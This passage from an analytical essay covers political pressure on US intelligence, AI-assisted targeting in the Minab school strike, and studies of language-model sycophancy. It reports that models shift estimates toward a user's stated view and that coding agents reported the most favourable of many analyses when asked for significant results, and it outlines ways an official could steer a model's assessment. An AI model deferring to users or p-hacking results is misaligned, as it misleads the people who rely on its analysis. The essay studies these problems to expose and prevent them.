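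On 22 August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, fired the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. The Associated Press' *Hegseth fires general whose agency's intel assessment of U.S. strikes on Iran* (2025) linked the dismissal to an assessment that had angered Trump. The Pentagon gave no official explanation, but the reported reason was a "loss of confidence", which Townhall's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth Fires DIA Director Following Iran Strike Report* describes as a common phrase for such changes. Two other senior officers lost their posts at the same time, so Hegseth may have had motives unrelated to Iran. Senator Mark Warner said the administration was treating intelligence as a "loyalty test" (*Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner*, 2025).

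Nobody has shown that the assessment caused Kruse's dismissal, but the suspicion that it did can be enough to deter analysts. His successor will probably hesitate to approve a similar finding, and a subordinate who notices this may decide not to write one.

### Was Iran about to attack?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump said the aim was to eliminate "imminent threats". Senior officials told reporters that day that there were signs Iran might strike first (Associated Press, 2026). The next day, officials acknowledged to congressional staff in closed briefings that no intelligence suggested Iran had planned to attack American forces first, according to two people familiar with the briefings (Bangor Daily News, 2026). The officials still said that Iran's ballistic missiles and allied militias posed an imminent threat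 to American interests (The News, 2026).

These claims are compatible if "imminent" means only that Iran had the means to do harm. Most people would take the word to mean an attack was coming soon, and the intelligence apparently did not support that. Trump's claim that Iran could "soon" have missiles able to reach the United States also contradicted a government assessment from the year before, according to Sherman (2026). Sen. Mark Warner called the attack "a war of choice" in an interview posted by his office (2026).

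Kent, who had pressed for the changes to the Venezuela memo, had become director of the National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses terrorist threats. *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat* (Kim, 2026) reports that he resigned on 17 March, saying he could not "in good conscience" back the war. He was the first Senate-confirmed official of Trump's second term to resign in protest, according to Al-Monitor's *MAGA split emerges in Trump's base as Joe Kent resigns* (2026). His earlier emails make it difficult to dismiss him as an opponent of the administration, but they don't show that he was right about Iran, and one resignation does not show what the agencies as a whole believed.

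Better evidence of that came the next day, when Gabbard testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Her written statement said Iran had made "no efforts" since the 2025 bombing to rebuild its capacity to enrich uranium. But she told the committee that Iran was "trying to recover from the severe damage", according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). When Warner asked why, Gabbard said she had skipped passages because time was short, which could explain an omission but not why she said something different in its place. Warner accused her of leaving out the parts that contradicted the president.

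Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, asked whether the agencies had judged Iran to be an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard answered that only the president could determine this (TIME, 2026), and she repeated it in the House the next day. She was partly right, because the president must decide whether a danger justifies war. But estimating whether and when another country will attack is a central task of intelligence, and an agency that leaves this to the president can't warn him if he is mistaken.

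In June 2025 it suited the White House to say that the bombs had destroyed Iran's nuclear programme. By February 2026 it needed the programme to be a danger again. An assessment that Iran was not rebuilding suited the first claim and undermined the second. This is a good reason to compare an assessment with what leaders wanted at the time, not just with what they usually want.

These accounts of the briefings, the testimony and Kent's resignation contain no evidence that machine analysis influenced the decision to attack Iran, whatever part it later played in selecting targets. Software may well have sorted or summarised some of the reports on Iran, since Gabbard said in June 2025 that all the agencies were using an intelligence community chatbot, according to MeriTalk.

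### Both sides allege bias

The administration says it is removing politics from intelligence. According to the CIA (2026), Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 CIA products in February 2026 because he judged that they were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had chosen them from hundreds it reviewed. Warner objected that intelligence professionals, not political appointees, should make such judgements (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products*, 2026). Some of the 19 may have been poor work, but the review would be easier to accept as neutral if people without a political stake had chosen them.

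Gabbard resigned in 2026 for family reasons. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no intelligence background, became acting director and dismissed at least 21 career staff of the National Intelligence Council, according to Curlee and Feinberg. CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026) reported further cuts, which a source defended by saying that the affected staff had no tasks or outdated ones. Jay Clayton has since become director. A survey by the CIA's ombudsman found that more staff were worried about political influence on analysis, according to Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026). Curlee argues that people in the agencies are learning from the dismissals to keep quiet.

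### If a model had written the memo

Suppose the council had used a language model to draft the Venezuela memo. Threats of dismissal or a lost pension would not have worked on the model, but a person in Kent's position could have changed the result in several other ways.

He could have chosen a different model. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested seven models on 400 international relations scenarios and found that some recommended escalation significantly more often than others. Those models are now old, but officials can still try several current models on a question and adopt the one whose answers they prefer. They could defend the choice by citing cost or speed.

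He could also have changed which sources the model received. The agencies disagreed about the gang mainly because they disagreed about the arrested migrants' statements. If someone had given the model those statements but left out the report on missing messages and payments, it would probably have produced something like the FBI's dissent. Every citation could be correct and every sentence faithful to the sources provided, yet the reader would never learn what was left out.

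The easiest way to get a desired conclusion may be to run the model repeatedly. Language models usually give somewhat different answers each time they are asked the same question. If a model concludes in one run out of ten that Venezuela directs the gang, an official who wants that conclusion can keep asking until he gets it. The chance of getting it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

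| Number of runs | Chance of at least one draft with the wanted answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

The official might need an afternoon to run the model thirty times. He can then circulate the thirtieth draft as the model's assessment, and that description would be literally true. To get the same result from people, he would have to ask thirty analysts, and some of the other 29 would probably complain to a journalist or the ombudsman. He can also choose among numerical estimates. If a model's estimates of some probability average 30 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, the highest of twenty will be around 45 per cent.

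### The same question in three wordings

An official can also get a different answer from a model by revealing which one he wants. In a hypothetical example, an adviser asks how likely a hostile state is to attack American forces within a month. He gives the model the same intelligence each time and changes only the introduction to the question. The percentages here are invented.

| Wording | Model's estimate | Odds of an attack |
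|---|---|---|
| "How likely is an attack within a month?" | 30% | 3 to 7 |
| "A colleague thinks an attack is coming. How likely is it?" | 40% | 2 to 3 |
| "I think an attack is coming. How likely is it?" | 60% | 3 to 2 |

Under the American standards, 30 per cent is "unlikely" and 60 per cent is "likely", so the adviser has reversed the assessment's main judgement without adding any intelligence.

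Not all of that change is sycophancy. If a well-informed colleague expects an attack, this is some evidence that one is coming, and a good analyst might raise her estimate a little. *BASIL* (2025) therefore separates the two effects. It first measures how far a model's answer moves when somebody else holds the belief, and then how much further it moves when the user holds it. In the example, the colleague's opinion multiplies the odds by about 1.6, and switching from the colleague to the user multiplies them by another 2.25. Only the second step is deference to the user, because the opinion is the same and only its owner has changed. (*BASIL* adds up changes in the logarithm of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds.)

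This comparison assumes that the user knows no more than the colleague. A real adviser might have seen a secret report that the model was not given. The adviser should then give the model the report or its content, so that the model can take it into account and a reader can see what changed the estimate.

### What the tests have found

*SWAY* (2026) measured sycophancy in six models on three sets of questions and found that models shifted further towards a user's position the more firmly the user expressed it. Commands had the strongest and most consistent effect. If that carries over to intelligence work, "Explain why an attack is coming" would push a model further towards that conclusion than "I suspect an attack is coming", although a busy official might consider the first an ordinary instruction. Earlier research summarised in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) found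 that a user's opinion could override a model's factual knowledge, whether or not the user claimed expertise. Opinions stated in the first person also had more influence than those attributed to someone else.

A model that remembers its user may tailor its answers to the user's opinion without being told it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people and compared models' replies with and without this background. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising one measure of excessive agreement by 45 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants also rated how closely the models' explanations of ten American political topics, such as immigration and trade, matched their own views. The background made the match closer only when the model could infer those views correctly. That limit offers little protection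 when the user is a president or cabinet secretary, whose views are widely reported.

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) tested AI coding agents under pressure similar to that faced by intelligence analysts. The researchers gave the agents data from published political science papers that had found little or no effect, and asked for a statistically significant result. The agents refused when the request was blunt. When the researchers described the same task as responsible reporting of uncertainty, the agents tried many ways of analysing the data and reported the most favourable result. This difference resembles Pillar's distinction between crude and subtle pressure. A request for "common sense", like Kent's, would be more likely to distort such a system's assessment than an order to lie.

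Forecasts are closer to a warning of attack. *CheatBench* (2026) asks models for a single probability, for example that regulators will approve a treatment that halts Alzheimer's disease by 2040. In some versions the user reveals a belief or a financial interest. Each model answers each of 28 prompts 100 times, because single replies vary by chance, and its score depends on how far its average moves towards the user's side. On a question about an investment, every model's estimate fell when the user had a financial interest, and it also fell when that interest was reversed. A test with only one version would have counted some of this general pessimism as agreement with the user.

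*Poli-Bias* (2026) uses a method suited to international conflicts. It keeps the facts and the task constant, changes the user's nationality, and checks whether the analysis becomes more favourable to the user's country. Each pair of answers scores +1 if it does, −1 if the analysis becomes less favourable and 0 if there is no clear direction. If 30 pairs out of 100 shifted towards the user's country, 10 shifted away and 60 showed no clear direction, the model's average score would be 0.2. Nearly all of an American agency's users have the same nationality, so the agency would do better to vary the user's office, for example by attributing the same question first to the White House and then to a sceptical senator. It should also vary the user's office and opinion separately, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) does with identity and opinion, because a model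 could defer to either.

Checking only the figures in an assessment would miss some of the distortion caused by political pressure. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes between factual and tonal sycophancy in statistical reports. A model's draft might keep a 30 per cent chance of attack in the text but use the title "Growing danger of attack". President Bush's daily briefings on Iraq, which were written by people, had a similar fault before 2003.

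### Making models less agreeable

*SWAY* found that telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. It worked better to have the model reason through a counterfactual, such as how it would answer if the user had taken the opposite position. *Ask don't tell*, another 2026 study, recommends turning the user's statement into a question before the model answers. An agency could automate this with software that removes the user's name, office and opinion and passes on only the question. This would cost little, but an adviser with relevant knowledge would have to submit that knowledge separately as evidence.

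Training can also make a model less sycophantic. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model far too flattering. The company then penalised sycophantic replies when it trained GPT-5, and reported in August that they were 69 per cent rarer than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent rarer among paying users. But the GPT-4o update had made a model used by hundreds of millions of people noticeably more agreeable, and a supplier could do the same to an agency's model by accident or to please a customer. Agencies would therefore have to repeat their tests after every update.

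### How a model could expose pressure

The public knows about Kent's emails because people who had read them described them to reporters. If he had typed the same requests to a model, a log could have recorded his exact words, the time and both versions of the draft, so investigators would not have had to rely on people who risked their careers by talking.

An inspector can also use repeated runs to check whether someone pushed an assessment towards a particular answer. Suppose a published assessment puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent. The inspector gives the same model the same intelligence, asks the neutral question 100 times and gets an average of 30 per cent. With the 8-point variation assumed above, the margin of error on that average is less than 2 points, so chance can't explain the gap. Somebody would then have to explain it, and there may be a good reason, such as a source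 that the model was not allowed to see.

It would be better to prevent the selection. An agency could fix the question, the sources and the number of runs before anyone sees an answer, then publish the middle estimate with the full range. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason. An official could still reject the result, but he would be overruling a known figure instead of quietly picking another.

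Models could also write dissents. The FBI disagreed about Venezuela because its own agents had questioned the migrants, and CSIS notes that agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect. A model could argue against every assessment, even those on which all the agencies agree, and no superior could punish it. But it would also object when there was no serious objection to make, so readers might start skipping its dissents. Senior Israeli officers ignored their own devil's advocate office before October 2023, and a machine's dissent would probably be even easier to ignore.

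A model with no safeguards would probably have been a weaker obstacle to Kent than Collins was. Collins gave way on the context but kept the conclusion, and his colleagues noticed what was happening. Tests suggest that a model would tend to move towards a firmly stated view, and it can't alert a reporter. With a fixed question, a complete log and an outsider able to rerun the analysis, the model might have been a stronger obstacle than Collins. But that would depend on who holds the log, and Curlee and Feinberg point out that the ombudsman for analysis answers to the same leaders who would apply the pressure.

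### A search for disloyal analysts

Those leaders have shown an interest in what analysts write to each other. In July 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Director's Initiatives Group, a team Gabbard had created, had sought emails and chat logs from the CIA, the National Security Agency, the DIA and other agencies. According to Marcus's summary in *Tulsi Gabbard demanding access to intel agency emails to find spies*, the group wanted to use AI to search them for employees who opposed Trump's agenda. The Post's unnamed insiders said the effort had not yet succeeded, and worried that putting so many agencies' messages in one place would create a "treasure trove" for foreign spies.

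A spokesperson for Gabbard disputed the report and said her team was working to end the politicization of intelligence. The group's official purpose includes "rooting out deep-seeded politicization" and finding unauthorised disclosures, according to ODNI's *Director's Initiatives Group (DIG)*. Six Democratic members of Congress asked the intelligence community's acting inspector general to investigate, in a letter published by Rep. Lofgren's office (2025). They asked which systems the group had entered, which contractors' technology it used and whether anyone had faced discipline as a result. The reports support the claim that Gabbard's team tried to get the messages, but they do not show that it ever ran the search.

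Checking analysts for bias can be legitimate, and software could do it by comparing how strictly they treat claims from each party. But a program that searches for opposition to the president would have trouble distinguishing a partisan from a good analyst. It would flag a sentence like "The evidence does not support the president's claim," which correctly summarizes the first Venezuela memo. Whoever wrote the program's instructions would have to define disloyalty, and could define it to include that sentence.

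Analysts had reason to take the threat seriously even if nobody ran the search. Earlier in 2025 Gabbard had dismissed more than 100 intelligence employees over personal and sexually explicit messages in official chatrooms, after an activist published the logs. Employees who expect a search will raise doubts about an assessment in person instead of by email. They will also be careful about what they type to a model, since their questions would reveal which of the president's claims they were checking. An investigator who later read the model's log would find few doubts in it and might conclude that the analysts had none.

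## The strike on the Minab school in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence still listed the building as a military site, although it had been a school for about ten years.

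At Minab the military only had to know what a building was, whereas analysts assessing whether Iran posed an imminent threat had to estimate its leaders' intentions. Google Maps showed a school at the site. Planners had run the day's targets through the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir, and people have argued since about whether the software or its users were at fault.

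### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school was one of more than thirty with that name, which mainly served families close to Iran's Revolutionary Guard and other state institutions. It shared a walled compound with a Guard base, but local children also attended. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, teachers learned that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning. They phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. One father came for his 10-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. About ten minutes after leaving with his son, he heard the explosions.

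A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, led by three independent experts, later placed the attack between 10.30 and 11.30 and identified the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reported the mission's finding that missiles had hit the school twice, a short time apart. The first strike hit the lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

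Counts of the dead range from 156 to 168. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the lowest count, from Minab's prosecutor, which includes 120 pupils. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and thinks the total could be as high as 168. Iranian state media give 168, the number the national football team wore on its jackets when it arrived at the World Cup. The government has used the deaths for propaganda, but Airwars worked from open sources over several months, so at least the lower end of the range looks reliable.

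### How a school stayed on the target list

The error began years before the war and passed through several offices:

1. Between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the base, according to The New York Times (2026). Satellite images showed that the watchtowers had gone and that the building now had three public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls.
2. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database from which the military develops its targets.
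3. Staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody corrected the database.
4. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, with a code that marked it as a military target.
5. Planners entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
6. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the school.

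The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times report that is the source for the account of the analyst's note. The main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data were 10 or 20 years old. So the Pentagon knew long before the war that entries could be out of date. Before the Iraq war, a warning about a known fabricator was lost in much the same way as the analyst's note.

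Old satellite images only partly explain the strike, though most accounts blame them. The Decoder cites a New York Times finding that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had painted walls and a playground, and an analyst had noticed them. Anyone checking what the building was for should have recognized a school even in the old imagery. Perhaps nobody checked because the database already listed a use for the building.

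The Defense Department's teams for limiting civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had also cut an office that was updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told Associated Press that colleagues already knew the list was out of date. The cuts removed people who might have found the error, although they didn't create it.

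Speed only partly explains the strike. American forces hit a target about every 86 seconds that day, and Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. But the school was at a fixed site, which could be checked in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who thought the compound had probably been on a list that the military had compiled over decades. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again in the day or two before a strike. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether Central Command carried it out.

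If looking at a recent image and searching the internet took half an hour per target, checking a thousand targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could finish in a little over six working days, but one person would need about three months. The military had years to check fixed sites, so the size of the team probably mattered more than the rush on the day of the strike.

### What Maven and Claude did

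The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Palantir has since turned it into a much broader system. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how a commander can identify a target and then select the forces to attack it by clicking on a screen. Albergotti writes that Maven combines satellite images, radar and reports from human sources, suggests possible targets and helps staff decide how to hit them, including the fuel and munitions. Work that took hours or days now takes minutes.

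Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, was part of Maven during the war, but accounts of its role differ. Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven "powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an air force officer, calls Claude an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven.

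These accounts may describe different tasks, and Claude's possible role in the Minab strike depends on which it performed. If it only summarised the file, an accurate summary would have repeated the mistake, because the database listed the site as military and the analyst's note was stored elsewhere. If it ranked candidate targets, it could have moved the school up the first day's list. Nobody has said publicly whether Claude handled this target.

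The word "suggested" is also ambiguous. Planners entered the Minab compound into Maven as a candidate and the software returned it as a recommendation, so Maven, unlike Lavender in Gaza, apparently did not discover its target. Albergotti reports that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already identified.

It is also unclear who approved the strike, how long the approval took and whether that person opened a satellite image. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He is probably right, but people also made the final decision in the Patriot and Lavender cases, so what the person checked before approving the Minab strike matters more than whether a person approved it.

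### Iran, the machine or its users

In March, President Donald Trump initially told reporters that the attack "was done by Iran", whose munitions he called very inaccurate. He later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that only a handful of American allies have these missiles, and that neither Iran nor Israel does. Trump also said at one point that he was not certain who was responsible and would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to Ynetnews' *Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*. By the summer he was saying that he had not read the Pentagon's report and didn't think "it was us".

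The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the United States had hit the school. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the president. Shalev reports that in May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Anzalone gives a weaker version of Cooper's statement, in which the inquiry linked the attack to American strikes on nearby military sites.

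Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. The public had just learned that the military was using Claude, and a thousand targets in a day seemed too many for people to have chosen. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the school. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argued that misunderstandings about AI were hiding a deeper issue, which is how quickly armies are giving up deliberation for speed.

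On 18 March Albergotti reported that humans were to blame, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign. They said analysts had missed changes in the satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can process far more information than people can, and concluded that the early suspicion of AI had "turned out to be wrong". Later evidence supports his account of where the error came from. But AI may still have contributed, because an error that people made years ago can go uncorrected when their successors expect a machine to catch it.

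Bloomberg reported on 18 September that officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review had described several preventable failures, including bad intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on Maven. Some users at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. According to Torpey, it is not clear why they thought it would.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual kind of automation bias, because the users were apparently relying on a warning feature that Maven did not have. As with the Patriot crews and Lavender's users, responsibility depends on why they expected one. If trainers or salesmen told Central Command's staff that Maven checked its sources, those trainers or salesmen bear much of the blame. If the staff assumed it, someone should still have told them that it did not. Palantir employs former senior officers,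 some with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters, so expert advice was available nearby.

Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality. That may well describe the contracts accurately. But Maven turned an old database entry into a recommended target, and a reader could easily take the recommendation as a sign that the entry had been checked, just as the standard format made the report on the Chinese ship seem more credible.

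Blaming reliance on Maven lets officials share the embarrassment with Palantir, which has its own reason to blame the data. The anonymous officials' account is still fairly credible, because they criticise the military's own staff for trusting the software and don't claim that it malfunctioned.

No American leader is on record blaming AI for the strike. The president blamed Iran, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Critics raised the subject of AI, and anonymous officials confirmed some of their suspicions. Denial and an unfinished inquiry seem to have been enough to protect leaders so far.

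### The UN mission, Congress and the unpublished report

The UN mission interviewed 73 people for its report, which covered Iran's repression of its own citizens as well as the war. It concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the school building was "the intended point of impact", so it rejected the idea that a missile had missed the base next door. Those who chose the target may not have known it was a school. The mission cited civil society groups that thought old intelligence and poor verification were the most likely explanation.

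The mission's harshest finding was that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". It held that the United States had acted recklessly, which means going ahead despite being aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. There is a good case that the institution was reckless, since auditors had criticised the database, the civilian-harm teams had nearly disappeared and target vetting was optional. The case against an individual officer may be weaker. If he sincerely believed that Maven would flag an old record, he was careless but perhaps not aware of the risk. His trust in Maven could therefore protect him from a finding of recklessness, even if he never used it as an excuse.

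The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the experts, as unserious, and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department also gave the findings no credibility. The experts' report also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so the charge that the experts favour Iran is hard to support. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that they called for independent investigations and full compensation for victims, but their findings are not binding. Shalev writes that the experts had contacted Washington three times without a reply.

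Congress has had little more success getting answers. The Pentagon has not publicly answered the House Democrats' March letter, citing the continuing investigation. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report. The three Democratic senators who wanted inspectors general to examine the Chinese ship case also asked for them to examine the Minab strike.

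The military's investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, CNN later reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Central Command commissioned the investigation and was reviewing the findings in the summer, although its own officers were among those who had to explain their actions. Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Bloomberg's sources said that by September the report had been nearly complete for months.

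*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the findings were still secret on 26 November. There is no public sign that anyone has been disciplined. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. The inquiry into the USS Vincennes also corrected the official story within weeks.

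Digital records helped the investigators establish that someone in the intelligence agencies had known about the school, because the archives contained the analyst's note from 2019. But the Pentagon controls the records, and the public has learned about them mostly through leaks. This seriously weakens the hope that machine analysis will make leaders answerable. Thompson's problem of many hands is also severe here, because the people who contributed to the strike include the staff who reviewed the entry without correcting it, the managers of the unconnected databases, whoever approved the target, and Hegseth, who cut the office that updated the no-strike lists.

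### Could software have caught the error?

Quite simple software could probably have caught it. Any of these checks would have given a reviewer a reason to stop:

| Check | What it should have found at Minab | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link the analyst's tool to the target database | The 2019 note | Somebody must have noticed the change and written it down |
| Show the age of the evidence | Imagery about seven years old | An old entry may still be correct |
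| Look up the location on public maps and websites | A school | An enemy could put false schools on a map |
| Compare old and new satellite images | New walls, entrances and a playground | Bases also build walls and sports fields |

Only the image comparison needs AI, and the military already had software for it. According to Albergotti, reviewers would normally request such a comparison when they noticed something odd. If nobody notices anything, no comparison is requested, so it would be better to run one on every fixed target. Some targeting experts have also proposed automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and referring any conflict to a person.

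After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies already. There are no published figures for how many bad targets they miss or how many good ones they flag. The change shows that such a check was feasible, but it does not prove that the earlier version was defective. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and therefore don't get them.

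Palantir has begun to include civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). If the company sells tools to find flaws in intelligence, it will have more trouble arguing that finding them is not its job.

An alert is useful only if somebody has time to deal with it. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, 10 have become civilian sites. If the software flags nine of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990 valid targets, somebody has to deal with about 59 alerts.

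| | Targets to check | Hours at 30 minutes each | Ten reviewers | One reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software, check everything | 1,000 | 500 | 50 hours each | 500 hours |
| Check only what the software flags | 59 | about 30 | 3 hours each | about 30 hours |

The software cuts the work to about a seventeenth. One person could then finish it in four working days, or ten people in a morning. But only 9 of the 59 alerts are real, and a tired reviewer who has just dismissed 20 false ones may dismiss the next without looking. The software also missed one civilian site.

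A site with old intelligence that the new functions miss may be more dangerous than before. In February, Central Command's staff were wrong to think that Maven would warn them about old intelligence. With the new functions, they would usually be right to expect a warning, so they would have even less reason to examine a target without one. A command could guard against this by having people check a random sample of the targets that the software passed, which would take more than one person.

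### Counting targets

While the Minab investigation went on, the military published impressive totals. They come from The Washington Institute and The Philadelphia Inquirer:

| Time since the war began | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 12 days | 5,500 | about 410 |
| 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 290 |

Cooper said that the United States had achieved its military objectives in less than forty days by weakening Iran's ability to project power. In July, he told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz.

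Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Commanders in Vietnam had made a similar mistake. John Arquilla, a longtime scholar of military strategy, argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air power failed again in Iran, even with AI's help.

The faster work brought some military benefits. Brennan cites an air force general who credited AI with cutting the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, a change that may well have saved crews. The Washington Post's sources also thought Maven and Claude had reduced Iran's ability to strike back. But neither benefit shows that 13,000 strikes brought the United States closer to its aims in the war.

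The headline of O'Connor's article says AI betrayed the war, but the article itself is less critical of the systems. Former officials told him that the systems had largely done what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but a poor one of the people who decided what it was for. Leaders could still have asked whether more strikes lead to victory, a question that Feldstein says the systems do not address. He says commanders use them mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

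Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Counting the targets struck can't replace such a check. The strike on the Minab school would count as a success, because the missiles hit the building that planners had selected.

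## Does blaming a machine work? Experiments on delegation and punishment

No American leader has publicly blamed AI for the strike on the Minab school, so nobody knows how well that excuse would work. Researchers have tested similar excuses, mostly on people playing for small sums or reading invented stories.

An officer who approves a strike because software recommended it might feel less responsible for the deaths. The public might also blame him less, or the army might punish him less. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, he might feel little guilt and still lose his command. An experiment that measures one effect therefore provides little evidence about the other two.

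### Paying for a machine's mistake

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested whether people get off more lightly when a machine fails on their behalf than when another person does. They ran the experiment with 149 participants at a German university:

1. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten picture puzzles.
2. The participant then chose whether his own answers or a delegate's would count. For 76 participants the delegate was another person in the room. For the other 73 it was a program that made mistakes as often as the people in the room did.
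3. The computer picked one of the ten answers at random. If it was right, a different participant received extra money.
4. That other participant could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to 40 points, worth 4 euros. He set the amounts in advance, one for each combination of own or delegated work and success or failure.

| Possible delegate | Outcome | Reward for using own work | Reward for delegating | Difference |
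|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Failure | 7.29 | 8.26 | +0.97 |
| Machine | Failure | 8.53 | 12.96 | +4.43 |
| Person | Success | 20.28 | 20.94 | +0.66 |
| Machine | Success | 23.78 | 27.00 | +3.22 |

Only the difference of 4.43 points, about 44 cents, was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that decision-makers can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. However, all the averages were rewards, so people who delegated to machines received larger average rewards after a failure rather than lighter punishments.

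The evidence is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. A significant result for machines and an insignificant one for people do not show that the two differ. The gap between them (4.43 versus 0.97) is about 3.5 points, and judging from the published significance levels, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in five. Machine delegators also did better after a success, by 3.22 points, which blame-shifting can't explain. Feier and colleagues call the finding a first indication that needs replication.

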